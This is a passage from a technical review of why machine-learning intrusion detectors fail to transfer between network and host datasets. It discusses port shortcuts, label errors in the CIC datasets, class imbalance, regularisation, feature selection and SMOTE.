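The models still relied on ports. In the decision tree, the five most important features were all port categories and together accounted for 83% of the total importance. In the feed-forward network they accounted for 73%. The tree's top feature was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack records in the source dataset, Edge-IIoTset, but in only 0.42% and 0.09% of those in the two target datasets, Gotham and WUSTL. Hakim and colleagues conclude that coarser categories moved the shortcut without removing it.

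The missing ports may be a fault in the data. The published scores imply that about half of the test records were attacks, so attack records without a destination port make up about 20% of all test records. ICMP messages have no ports, but they are only 11.5% of the training traffic, and nearly all the rest is TCP, which always has a port. If the test and training samples are comparable, many records probably lost their port or had their protocol misread during export or processing.

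Hakim and colleagues do not establish that reliance on port categories is sufficient to explain the failure on the other networks, though they consider it so. They publish no cross-network scores for models trained without ports, and their comparison covers only attack records. A detector that relies on a cue missing from the target's attacks should miss those attacks, but in WUSTL the tree caught nearly all of them and failed because it also flagged nearly all the normal traffic. Explaining these false alarms also requires the frequency of each feature in normal records.

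A fuller comparison therefore needs the frequency of each important feature in both attack and normal records, on both the source and the target. For example, the port might be missing from 40% of attacks and 2% of normal records on the source, but from 0.4% of attacks and 5% of normal records on the target. A missing port would then be 20 times more common in attacks on the source, but 12.5 times more common in normal records on the target. A detector that relies on this feature will tend to miss attacks and flag normal activity on the target.

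A feature can have similar frequencies in both datasets and still be an artifact of how they were made. For botnet traffic, mRMR ranked the destination port first in both LycoS datasets, and all the botnet flows in each went to a single port. Two-feature models transferred well between the datasets. D'hooge and colleagues list the botnet program ARES in both CIC recordings, and a second, Zeus, in the 2018 recording. The detector may have learned only the port that the experimenters used both times, and an attacker can choose another.

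### Look for errors and implausible successes

Sometimes the features are reasonable but the records are wrong. Four groups have found faults in the CIC datasets, the best-studied case.

- Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found problems in how CIC-IDS2017 generated traffic, built flows, computed features and assigned labels. They rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the flows.
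- Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, found duplicated and miscalculated features, misread protocols and inconsistent handling of closing connections. They wrote a new program to compute the flows, which produced the LycoS version, and every algorithm they tested did better on it.
- Lanvin and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, found duplicated packets and mislabelled attacks, and published a correction for CICFlowMeter.
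- Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, examined both recordings. According to Cantone and colleagues, they found wrong labels on 6.67% of flows in CIC-IDS2017 and 7.53% in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and on more than 75% for some attacks.

Such errors can arise when a program groups packets into flows. A TCP connection ends with several short packets. If the program ends the flow at the first of them, the rest become a second, nearly empty flow. When flows are labeled by time and address, the leftover from an attack connection is also labeled an attack, although it looks like the end of any other connection. A detector that learns to flag these leftovers will raise false alarms on ordinary traffic.

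An odd result for one attack can reveal an error in the dataset. Cantone and colleagues' models had an MCC near 1 on botnet flows when trained and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but only a little above 0.6 on CIC-IDS2017. The gap disappeared in the LycoS versions of the datasets, so errors in the original flows or labels probably caused it.

However, correcting the data did not make detectors transfer better. The mean cross-dataset MCC was about 0.36 between the two original recordings and 0.19 between the LycoS versions. One possible reason is that CICFlowMeter made the same mistakes in both originals, so a detector trained on one could use them on the other. Nobody has tested this, and the LycoS versions also differ from the originals in which days and how many normal flows they include.

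Anyone can check a dataset's labels by drawing about 50 random flows from each attack campaign and reading their packets in a tool such as Wireshark. If 6.67% of a campaign's labels are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 97% chance of including at least one error. Sampling each campaign separately works better than sampling the dataset as a whole, because the errors concentrate in a few attacks.

Scores that are too good for the information in the records are also suspect. Cross-site scripting plants malicious code in a web page, and analysts recognise it by the text of the request, which flow records do not contain. Campos still found fairly high recall for this attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, even with whole campaigns held out. Campos thinks the likely explanation is a side effect of how the experimenters ran the attack, such as its timing or the number of bytes sent, but did not test this.

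Results from D'hooge and colleagues fit the hypothesis. Within CIC-IDS2017, an XGBoost model caught 95% of the flows from web attacks, a group that also includes password guessing and SQL injection, and 99% of its alarms were correct. On the two days of web attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the models with the highest F1 caught 28% and 24%. Success within one dataset also depends on the set-up. Cantone and colleagues trained a separate model on each web attack and got weak results even when they tested on the same dataset.

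For the 2017 recording, the experimenters attacked the website with a script that controlled a browser. A direct test would be to run the same script with harmless text in the forms. If the detector still raised alarms, it would have learned to recognise the script.

### Compare the detector with a rule that memorises

A learned detector should do better than a list of things seen in training. Guerra and colleagues compared one such list, an allowlist of program names and paths, with four learned detectors on four E3 hosts. The learned detectors included Theseus, which they built as a reference. Each learned detector raised an alarm only when a score exceeded the highest score among normal validation records.

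The allowlist had the best F1 and MCC on all four hosts. The table compares its results with those of the best learned detector. The numbers of attack processes found are calculated from the published precision and recall. The last three columns describe the data.

| Host | Alarms from the allowlist | Attack processes it found | Allowlist F1 | Best learned F1 | Completeness | Entropy (bits) | Signal quality |
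|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 36 | 15 of about 1,430 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 24.0% | 7.25 | 1.74 |
| FiveDirections | 322 | 1 of 26 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 42.4% | 9.35 | 3.97 |
| Trace | 700 | 40 of 49 | 0.107 | 0.008 | 53.0% | 5.56 | 2.95 |
| THEIA | 226 | 40 of 67 | 0.273 | 0.251 | 87.0% | 7.72 | 6.72 |

The allowlist is a poor detector, and on FiveDirections it was nearly useless. But on Trace it found 40 of the 49 attack processes just by flagging unfamiliar names. A learned detector would have to find those 40 with fewer false alarms, or find the other nine, before there was evidence that it had learned more than which names are familiar.

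The comparison depends heavily on the threshold. When Guerra and colleagues lowered Theseus's threshold on THEIA to 0.6 of its original value, its F1 rose from 0.251 to 0.623, with a false-positive rate of 0.0003 against 0.0024 for the allowlist. Velox, another learned detector, had a higher F1 than the allowlist on Trace at 0.3 of its original threshold, although with more false alarms. On CADETS and FiveDirections, neither detector found many attack processes at any threshold tested. The researchers knew the test results when they compared these thresholds, so the gains were possible with the detectors' scores, but a user choosing a threshold without those results might not have achieved them.

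What the rule memorises also matters. When Guerra and colleagues listed exact command lines instead of names and paths, the rule flagged 28% of the normal processes on Trace (690,666). Harmless commands often contain a new file name or number, so this rule is too weak to be a useful baseline. For network flows, a simple memorisation baseline is to flag any flow whose features exactly match an attack flow in the training data. After a random split, it would catch almost all of the Slowhttptest flows described above.

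Guerra and colleagues also measured how much text the recordings contain for a detector to learn from. They looked at the fields that describe processes, files and network connections, such as paths and command lines.

- Completeness, *C*, is the fraction of these fields that contain a value.
- Entropy, *H*, measures how varied the words in the filled fields are. A field that always contains the same word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with eight equally common words has 3 bits. *H* is the average over the fields, weighted by how many records fill each one.
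- Signal quality is *Q* = *C* × *H*.

If half of the fields are filled and their average entropy is 3 bits, *Q* is 1.5. CADETS has a low *Q* because most of its file records have no path, and its nearly 225,000 processes share only 130 command lines, dominated by simple ones such as *sleep* and *top*. THEIA has the highest *Q*, and it was the only host on which Theseus clearly beat the other learned detectors. Theseus's average precision there (precision averaged over all levels of recall) was 0.551, and the next best detector's was 0.088.

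This pattern comes from four hosts that also differ in their attacks and normal activity, and Guerra and colleagues call *Q* descriptive. *Q* ranks FiveDirections second, although every detector failed there. One reason may be that *Q* includes files and network connections, while the test scores only processes. Only 1.5% of the process fields on FiveDirections have a value. Calculating *Q* from the paper's figures for processes alone gives 0.06 for FiveDirections, 0.95 for CADETS, 1.4 for Trace and 5.0 for THEIA, which fits the results better. Random file names can also raise entropy without helping to find attacks.

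### Measure how far attacks are from normal activity

An anomaly detector can work only if attacks look less like the training data than normal activity does. Xiao and colleagues measured this for Magic, which uses the types of nodes and arrows in a provenance graph and ignores text. For each node, they looked at everything within two steps, up to 100 neighbours, and counted each combination of node type, arrow type and node type, such as "process reads file". The distance between two nodes with counts *c* and *c′* is

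*d* = √(Σ (*cᵢ* − *c′ᵢ*)²)

They then divided the attack nodes' distance from the training data by the normal test nodes' distance from it. Suppose a program in the training data reads three files. A normal process that reads four is at distance 1 from it. An attack process that reads three files and opens six network connections is at distance 6, so the ratio is 6. A ratio near 1 would mean that Magic has little basis for telling attack nodes from normal ones.

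Xiao and colleagues calculated the ratio for the E3 data and six of their own tests, including the transfers between Windows and Linux. After they removed one outlier, the ratio's correlation with Magic's performance, measured as recall divided by false-positive rate, was 0.71 (*p* = 0.02). They report a similar correlation with AUROC.

This weakly supports the idea that Magic fails when attacks resemble normal activity. A correlation of 0.71 with that *p*-value implies about ten data points, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.93. The points are also not independent, because several of the tests share an attack, and the result covers only one detector. The distance uses raw counts, so a busy process can be far from the training data just because it does more of the same things. Dividing each count by the node's total would show whether the kind of activity also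 differs.

The ratio needs labelled attacks, so it can explain a failure after a test but cannot predict one on a new host.

### How imbalance adds to these failures

Most training methods minimise an average error over all records, so an attack influences the model in proportion to the number of records it produces. In CIC-IDS2017, the flooding tools Hulk and LOIC and a port scan account for 93% of the attack flows. A model that finds one cue for each of these three already has a low average error, and the 21 SQL injection flows hardly affect the model. This may be one reason so few features are enough for a high score, and the score is a poor measure of how well the model detects rare attacks.

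The same problem exists among the attack types. When Campos trained models to name each type of attack in UNSW-NB15, they were consistently right only on normal traffic and the largest attack class, Generic. They labeled many flows from smaller classes as Exploits, the second-largest attack class. Campos attributes this mostly to the imbalance in class sizes.

A detector can also miss an attack class that has many records. DDoS is the largest attack class in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with 1.26 million flows, yet the XGBoost model that had to name every attack type found only 0.2% of them. A separate model that distinguished DDoS from everything else found 68.4%, although only half of its alarms were correct. The records therefore contained a signal that the combined model did not use. The 1.26 million flows also come from only three campaigns, so they vary much less than their number suggests.

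On hosts, Xiao and colleagues suspect that the narrow mix of activity in their Linux recordings had a similar effect, but they did not change the mix to test this.

### Test whether a suspected cause is the real one

The checks above identify features that may cause poor transfer. To show that one does, a researcher has to change it, retrain the detector and test it on the same target.

1. Remove the feature along with any others that carry the same information. If only the exact port goes, a model can use the port category instead.
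2. Retrain with several random seeds and score the new models on both the source and the target.
3. Compare the scores with those of the original model. If the source score falls and the target score rises, the feature was a shortcut. If both fall, it carried real information. If the target score does not change, the cause lies elsewhere or the model has found a substitute.

By this standard, the evidence for dataset errors is the strongest. Several groups corrected the records and retrained their models, and scores within the dataset improved. But the test records changed too, as in the comparison by Campos, so part of the gain may come from an easier test. Scoring the original and retrained models on the same corrected test set would show how much of the gain comes from the corrected training data.

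Guerra and colleagues changed one input at a time in Theseus. Adding each node's number of connections raised average precision on CADETS from 0.089 to 0.215 and lowered it on THEIA from 0.551 to 0.312. The scores varied between training runs, but the results suggest that connection counts help when the text contains little information and can hurt when it contains a lot. Each model was tested only on the host where it was trained, so the experiment does not show which inputs transfer to other hosts.

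The evidence on port categories, web attacks, uniform flows and distance is still correlational. For ports, an experiment to test for causation would be easy to run, because Hakim and colleagues use public data and have released their code.

A researcher can also edit single records without retraining. If changing only the destination port of an attack flow makes the alarm disappear, the detector depended on the port, and an attacker could evade it the same way. The edits have to be ones a real attacker could make. Hakim and colleagues also ran an automated search for small changes that make a model misclassify records, and how well a model resisted these changes did not match how well it transferred to another network. The LSTM had the best F1 of the four models on Gotham, but under this attack its accuracy on 100 records from the network it was trained on fell to 0.06.

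## Regularising the model and cutting features

When a detector does badly on another system, the easiest things to try are a simpler model and fewer features. Both are standard remedies for overfitting, and neither needs records from the target system. They reduce overfitting to noise, meaning patterns that appear by chance in a handful of training records. They mostly leave shortcuts in place, because a shortcut holds throughout the source data.

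### How the controls work

A decision tree checks one condition at each level, such as whether a flow lasted more than two seconds, and assigns a label at the end of the branch, called a leaf. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves, and a tree of depth 10 has up to 1,024. With that many, some leaves contain very few training records, and the tree may learn to flag a particular length because a dozen flows happened to share it. Limiting the depth, or requiring a minimum number of records in each leaf, helps prevent this.

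Linear models and neural networks multiply their inputs by weights. A weight penalty makes large weights costly during training:

penalised error = average error on the training records + λ × Σ *wⱼ*²

The user chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. Fitting a pattern found in only a few records barely lowers the average error, so a large weight for it adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error. Penalising the absolute size of each weight instead of its square pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model.

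Dropout and early stopping are two more common controls for neural networks. Dropout randomly switches off some inputs or internal units at each training step, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. Early stopping ends training when the error on held-back records stops falling. If those records come from the same recording as the training data, early stopping protects against memorising individual records but not against learning the quirks of the recording. The benefit also varies by task. In *Regularisation in neural networks* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, methods such as dropout raised F1 in one problem domain and lowered it in another.

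An autoencoder learns to rebuild its input, so it needs a constraint that stops it from simply copying everything, attacks included. The usual constraint is a bottleneck, a middle layer so narrow that the network has to summarise each record in a few numbers. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) pointed out that most researchers justified the bottleneck by analogy and never compared it with a network that lacked one. A bottleneck also doesn't guarantee that the network will rebuild anomalies poorly. According to *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025), autoencoders can rebuild obvious anomalies accurately, including some far outside the range of the normal data. Masking is an alternative. *SAFE* (2025) hides parts of each traffic record and trains an autoencoder to predict them from the rest, so copying doesn't help. The autoencoder learns how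 features of normal traffic depend on one another, but some of those dependencies may be specific to the computer network that supplied the training data.

Choosing a simpler family of models limits complexity from the start. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), for example, has one weight per feature and a threshold. Feature selection limits the model's inputs. Some methods rank the features by how much information they carry about the label, some train a model and keep the features it used most, and some try many combinations and keep the one with the best score.

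### Why a shortcut survives

Suppose that half of the source's records are attacks and that each record has two yes-or-no features. Feature *b* describes behaviour, such as many failed logins in a minute, and matches the label in 90% of records. Feature *s* is a shortcut, such as a network setting on the machine that ran the attacks, and matches the label in 99%. On the target system, *b* still matches in 90% of records, but *s* matches in only 50%, which is no better than chance.

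Write "attack" as +1 and "normal" as −1 for the label and both features, and assume that the two features make their errors independently. A linear model computes the score *w*ₛ*s* + *w*_b*b* and flags the record if the score is positive. Minimising the squared error plus λ(*w*ₛ² + *w*_b²) means solving

(1 + λ)*w*ₛ + 0.784*w*_b = 0.98

0.784*w*ₛ + (1 + λ)*w*_b = 0.80

Here 0.98 and 0.80 are the correlations of *s* and *b* with the label, and 0.784 is their correlation with each other.

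| λ | Weight of *s* | Weight of *b* | Accuracy on the source | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.916 | 0.082 | 99% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.246 | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.067 | 99% | 50% |

As λ grows, the weight of *s* falls and moves closer to that of *b*, but it remains the larger of the two at every value of λ. The sign of the score therefore always follows *s*, and the penalty changes no decisions. A detector that used only *b* would be right 90% of the time on both systems. But it would make ten times as many errors on the source as one that follows *s*, so the source data give no reason to prefer it.

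The other controls fail here in the same way. A tree of depth 1 splits on *s*, and a tree of depth 2 makes the same decisions. Dropping each input half the time has the same average effect in this model as setting λ to 1. Training that starts from zero weights raises the weight of *s* faster, so the model still relies mainly on *s* if training stops early. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights removes *b* first, and so does any method that keeps the most informative feature.

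A penalty can change which rule a model learns when two rules fit the source about equally well. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, that had learned to classify sequences of symbols. Without a weight penalty, 18 of 30 one-layer models learned a rule based on the first symbol, and they were right only about 55% of the time on unfamiliar kinds of sequence. With the penalty, every one-layer model learned a counting rule instead. A penalty may therefore help when the shortcut has no advantage on the source, but in the example above the shortcut has a large one.

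### Tree depth and new campaigns

Campos provides the most direct evidence on tree depth, from tests of random forests and XGBoost models with maximum depths of 3, 5, 7 and 10 on held-out campaigns. The table compares depths 3 and 10. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and class sizes.

| Test data | Model | Depth | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
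| CIC-IDS2017 | Random forest | 3 | 0.303 | 0.196 | 0.289 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Random forest | 10 | 0.382 | 0.022 | 0.519 |
| CNS-IDS2017 | Random forest | 3 | 0.888 | 0.024 | 0.905 |
| CNS-IDS2017 | Random forest | 10 | 0.667 | 0.003 | 0.797 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 3 | 0.686 | 0.142 | 0.767 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 10 | 0.502 | 0.011 | 0.665 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 3 | 0.474 | 0.029 | 0.596 |
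| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 10 | 0.458 | 0.032 | 0.577 |
| CNS-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 3 | 0.912 | 0.003 | 0.949 |
| CNS-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 10 | 0.767 | 0.003 | 0.863 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | XGBoost | 3 | 0.429 | 0.069 | 0.580 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | XGBoost | 10 | 0.325 | 0.017 | 0.485 |

The shallow forest has a higher F1 than the deep one on two datasets and a much lower F1 on CIC-IDS2017. But its advantage on the two datasets depends on what share of the flows are attacks, because there it catches more attacks and raises about ten times as many false alarms. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, attacks are 58% of the flows that Campos kept. At the original share of about 17%, the same recall and false-positive rates would give the shallow forest an F1 of 0.58 and the deep one 0.65. On CNS-IDS2017, the deep forest would have the higher F1 once attacks fell below about 6% of flows. At 1%, the shallow forest would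 score about 0.4 and the deep one about 0.7. Lowering the deep forest's alarm threshold might have had much the same effect as making its trees shallower.

The loss on CIC-IDS2017 looks like underfitting, because the shallow forest both missed more attacks and raised nine times as many false alarms. A forest averages its trees, so if each tree is too simple, the average usually is too. XGBoost adds trees that correct earlier ones, so it can build a complex model from shallow trees. This may be why depth 3 was its best setting on all three datasets. The clearest gain from regularisation in these tests was on CNS-IDS2017, where recall rose from 0.767 to 0.912 at the same false-positive rate. Depth 3 was the smallest that Campos tried, so a shallower setting might do better.

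All of these tests change the attack campaign but keep the network the same. Campos does not report results for transfer between networks by tree depth, so it is unknown whether shallow trees also help when the network changes.

### Simpler families of models

In the transfer tests by Cantone and colleagues, LDA produced both the best of the 16 results, an MCC of 0.604, and the worst, −0.153. They suggest that LDA's lower complexity reduced overfitting. On LOIC, the flooding tool, LDA reached an MCC of 0.619 when trained on the original 2018 recording and tested on the 2017 one, while the other three classifiers scored close to zero.

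But LDA averaged 0.29 over the four transfers, no better than the random forest (0.30) or XGBoost (0.32), and beat only the single decision tree (0.19). The threshold caused part of this failure, because LDA's AUROC in the worst case was 0.57, slightly better than chance. A weighted sum can fail this way when a feature takes larger values on the target, because the sum keeps growing with the feature, whereas a tree treats all values above its highest split the same.

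Cantone and colleagues also searched over several regularisation settings, including tree depth and LDA's shrinkage, which damps the estimated relationships between features. They chose the settings using a random sample of the source's training data. As in the two-feature example, any setting that makes good use of a shortcut scores well in such a search.

Making the model very small does not help either. The four models that Hakim and colleagues moved between industrial networks were only 4.7 to 7.9 kilobytes each, yet they did badly on both targets.

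### Choosing features on the source

Classifiers with fewer features sometimes transferred better in Cantone and colleagues' experiments. As the number of features rose from 1 to 20, within-dataset scores rose too, but scores in 11 of the 16 cross-dataset settings peaked at three to five features. The mean cross-dataset MCC was 0.15, about half of what the same classifiers achieved with all the features. The peaks were therefore usually low, and finding them would have required labels from the target.

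The selection method may also have made transfer harder, because it chose the features that best separated attacks from normal traffic in the source, and those can be the ones that differ most between recordings. When Cantone and colleagues combined all the features, flows from the flooding tool Hulk partly overlapped in the two LycoS recordings, but they looked substantially different on the two selected features. Slowloris was an exception, as its within-dataset score on the CIC recordings fell with only two features while its cross-dataset score rose. In both recordings the top feature was the average gap between the server's packets, which plausibly reflects how this slow attack works.

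Kılıç and Şengül (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on CIC-IDS2017 to sort flows into eight classes. They used SHAP to rank the 80 features by importance to the model, retrained on the highest-ranked ones and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

| Features given to the random forest | Macro-F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
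|---|---|
| All 80 | 0.127 |
| SHAP top 20 | 0.166 |
| The 10 in the top 20 of both models | 0.165 |
| SHAP top 20 without ports | 0.208 |
| 20 chosen by hand | 0.122 |

XGBoost's macro-F1 was between 0.114 and 0.119 with every feature set. A detector that labelled every flow as normal would score about 0.113, because it would get an F1 of 0.91 on normal traffic and zero on the other seven classes, so XGBoost detected almost no attacks. Even the forest's best result averages an F1 of only about 0.1 on the attack classes. Within CIC-IDS2017, the macro-F1 had been as high as 0.994.

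Kılıç and Şengül computed the rankings on CIC-IDS2017 alone and kept the model settings fixed, so target data did not influence the main comparison. The result without ports is less reliable because they added it as an extra experiment and judged it by its score on the target. They had also replaced missing port numbers in the 2018 data with zeros. Cantone and colleagues note that the published 2018 files lack four columns that identify flows, probably including the source port. If so, the forest was trained on real port numbers and then tested on zeros for most of the target, and removing ports corrected this fault in the data preparation as well as removing a possible shortcut.

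They ran everything with one random seed, which makes the smaller gain, from 0.127 to 0.166, hard to trust. Atif and Ali trained a random forest on UNSW-NB15 with four seeds, and its F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 ranged from 0.566 to 0.759. Kılıç and Şengül's forest had the same top 20 SHAP features whether they used 400 flows or 10,000, so the check takes little compute. But a stable ranking only means the model relies on the same features each time, and those can be shortcuts.

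### Removing suspect features in groups

Atif and Ali looked for shortcuts by training a one-question tree on each feature and examining any feature that reached an F1 above 0.90 by itself. One suspected shortcut was the time-to-live, a counter that the sender's operating system sets, usually to 64, 128 or 255, and that each router lowers by one. It indicates what kind of machine sent a packet and how far away that machine was. In UNSW-NB15, different machines produced the attacks and the normal traffic.

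Atif and Ali removed the suspect features in stages, producing the three feature sets described earlier. Removing the time-to-live features gave an F1 score of 0.049 on the target. Also removing four packet-length features lowered it to 0.028, and then removing the server's TCP flags and the TCP window sizes raised it to 0.812. Atif and Ali suggest that the packet lengths carried some useful information along with the shortcut, so removing them at first lowered the score. They did not test this, and both early scores are so low that the difference between them may mean little. A simpler explanation is that the model kept relying on the remaining suspect features until all of them were gone. The final feature set did not work in the other direction, where XGBoost's F1 was 0.073.

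Designing features by hand has not solved the problem either. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* trained a model on just 12 entropy features, which measure how spread out quantities such as packet sizes are. When the model was trained on CIC-IDS2017 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, its reported F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.606 and its AUROC fell to 0.530, close to chance. It caught 6.4% of the attacks. At that recall the F1 for attacks is at most 0.12, so the 0.606 must be an average that includes normal traffic. *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026), which studied botnets on household and other connected devices, also found poor transfer. Its results depended on the combination of features and classifier, so a feature set that works for one model may fail for another.

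A better approach is to select features by how well they work on a second dataset. *IoTGeM* (2024) used a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of the best feature sets found so far to create new ones. Over 25 generations, it scored each set by training on one dataset and measuring F1 on another, so a feature that worked only on the training network did not raise the score. The final test needs a third dataset, because the second has already influenced the choice of features.

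Some papers claim generalisation across datasets from results that do not measure how a trained detector performs on a network it has not seen. *nCMD* (2026) reports under the heading "cross-dataset generalization" that its feature selection improved macro-F1 on several benchmarks, but it scored each benchmark separately. *From Detection to Response* (2026) attributes good results on two datasets to generalisation, but it adjusted the class balancing for each.

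### Adding clusters to an autoencoder

A more elaborate regulariser changes how an autoencoder arranges its compressed records. Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz (2026) applied it to a detector that keeps learning as new data arrive, in *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection*. They hoped that normal activity from different periods would occupy separate regions of the compressed space, so that learning new activity would not overwrite the old.

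Their model compresses each record into four numbers. They added eight movable points, called centroids, to this compressed space, and trained the model with the loss

*L* = *L*_autoencoder + 50 × (*L*_attract + *L*_repel)

The attraction term pulls each record toward its nearest centroid, and the repulsion term pushes centroids apart when the distance between them is less than 3. Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz tried two anomaly scores, the usual reconstruction error and the distance to the nearest centroid. The table gives the mean area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) over three runs. PR-AUC summarises precision over all levels of recall. NSL-KDD is an older set of network connection records.

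| Dataset | No clusters | Clusters, reconstruction error | Clusters, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADFA-LD | 0.151 | 0.187 | 0.159 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.871 | 0.864 | 0.780 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.950 |

On ADFA-LD, the clusters helped in all three runs when reconstruction error was the score. Backward transfer, the average change in performance on earlier tasks after the model has learned later ones, rose from −0.005 to +0.007. The version without clusters used a different setting for detecting changes in the data, but it scored 0.152 with the matching setting, so the difference in settings does not explain the gain. On the two network datasets, using clusters with reconstruction error did slightly worse than using no clusters. Scoring by distance gained 0.006 on UNSW-NB15 and lost 0.09 on NSL-KDD.

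The gain on ADFA-LD is small in absolute terms. A random score gets a PR-AUC equal to the attack share, and 12.5% of the dataset's traces are attacks. If the share among the test records is similar, even 0.187 is not far above chance. Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz have not identified what caused the improvement. It cannot be the intended separate regions, because every ADFA-LD record they plotted from the run they examined ended up at the same centroid.

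Each model was tested only on the dataset it was trained on. On ADFA-LD, the inputs were raw system-call numbers, which tie the model to one numbering scheme.

### Using these controls on a new system

None of these studies shows that regularisation alone closes the gap between source and target. It can still improve detection of new campaigns on a familiar network, as it did for XGBoost on CNS-IDS2017, and shallow boosted trees take very little effort to try. Comparing models at the same false-positive rate, rather than by F1 at their default thresholds, distinguishes a better detector from one that only raises more alarms.

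A sample of unlabelled records from the target system helps in choosing features before training. Any feature that is missing, constant or on a different scale in that sample should be removed, even if it is informative on the source system. Related features should be removed together, because a model that loses the exact port can use a port category instead, and one that loses the time-to-live can use the TCP window size.

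## Rebalancing and augmenting the training data

Rebalancing and augmentation change the training records or how much each one counts, whereas a weight penalty or a shallower tree changes the model. Rebalancing gives rare attacks more weight during training, which mostly affects how readily a detector raises an alarm. Augmentation adds altered or synthetic records, which can help on another system only if they differ from the original records in the way the target system differs from the source system.

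### What imbalance does during training

Training lowers the average loss, a measure of error, over all records. If *p* is the attack share,

average loss = (1 − *p*) × average loss on normal records + *p* × average loss on attack records

If one record in 10,000 is an attack, and attack and normal records start with the same average loss, eliminating the attack loss would lower the total loss only as much as cutting the normal loss by 0.01%. The normal records therefore largely determine what the model learns.

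One result of the imbalance is that the detector rarely raises an alarm at the usual threshold, a probability of 0.5. Denial-of-service (DoS) flows make up 0.64% of UNSW-NB15. At that share, a well-fitted classifier reaches 0.5 only when a flow's features are at least 155 times as common among DoS flows as among the rest. A neural network in *From Detection to Response*, trained without correcting for the imbalance, caught 0.3% of the DoS flows. The records may still contain enough information to detect the attack, in which case a lower threshold would catch many of the missed flows.

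A shortage of distinct examples is harder to fix. For example, Campos counts the 21 SQL injection flows in CIC-IDS2017 as a single campaign. Adjusting a threshold or weight gives the model no information about what SQL injection looks like with a different tool.

### Undersampling and class weights

Undersampling discards normal records at random until the classes are closer in size. This makes training faster but also removes rare kinds of normal activity, which a detector needs in order to avoid false alarms. When Campos cut the normal flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from 13.5 million to 2 million, a harmless program with ten flows had a one-in-five chance of disappearing from the data. Campos also undersampled the normal flows used for training, and transfer between the two CIC recordings was still poor. Campos did no run without this second step, so its effect is unknown.

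Class weights keep every record and multiply its loss by a number that depends on its class. A common choice is

*w* = *N* / (2 × *N*_class)

where *N* is the number of training records and *N*_class is the number in that class. With DoS flows at 0.64%, each one gets a weight of 78 and every other flow a weight of about 0.5. Copying the DoS flows until both classes are the same size has nearly the same effect.

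*From Detection to Response* added such steps one at a time. Recall on DoS flows rose from 0.3% to 28.4% with class weights, to 71.2% with copied DoS flows, to 84.9% with fewer normal flows, and to 97.6% with the model chosen by F1. The paper gives no false-positive rates for the intermediate steps, so some or all of the gain could come from raising more alarms. The 97.6% is also doubtful, because the final results list that recall for another class, distributed DoS, and 88.9% for DoS.

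### SMOTE

The Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE), published in 2002, creates new attack records between existing ones. It picks an attack record *x*ᵢ, finds its five nearest neighbours among the other attack records, chooses one of them, *x*ⱼ, at random, and computes

*x*_new = *x*ᵢ + λ(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one flow lasts 2 seconds and has 10 packets, and its neighbour lasts 3 seconds and has 14 packets. With λ = 0.25, the new flow lasts 2.25 seconds and has 11 packets.

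SMOTE places every new record on a straight line between two real ones. The 21 SQL injection flows have at most 105 such lines, so even if SMOTE created two million flows to match the normal class, all of them would lie on those lines. No feature can go above its highest value in the real flows or below its lowest. In the LycoS 2018 data, all web flows from the flooding tool LOIC have the same average packet length, so every synthetic flow made from them would have it too and would not represent another tool's attack.

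Some interpolated records could not exist. Port 4080 is halfway between ports 80 and 8080 but has nothing to do with either service. On 32-bit Linux, system call 4 (*write*) is halfway between 3 (*read*) and 5 (*open*). Related features can also become inconsistent. If one flow has 10 packets averaging 100 bytes and another has 20 averaging 200, the midpoint has 15 packets, 2,500 bytes in total and an average of 150 bytes, but 2,500 bytes over 15 packets is an average of about 167.

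*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets from many fields, using six learning methods. G-mean in the table is the square root of the product of recall and the fraction of normal records left unflagged.

| Measure | Share of 636 comparisons in which SMOTE did better | Depends on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% | Yes |
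| F1 | 61.8% | Yes |
| AUROC | 49.7% | No |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% | No |

SMOTE usually improved the scores that depend on a threshold, but it improved the ranking of records in only about half of the comparisons by AUROC and a third by PR-AUC. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without resampling raised G-mean by about 0.04 more than SMOTE did, and class weights did no worse than SMOTE. An older benchmark by Kovács, which Intharah and colleagues also describe, is more favourable to SMOTE. Averaged over its 104 datasets, SMOTE raised the AUROC of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881, but the benchmark left out strong tree ensembles, class weights and tuned thresholds. Both benchmarks train and test on the same dataset, so neither measures transfer to other systems.

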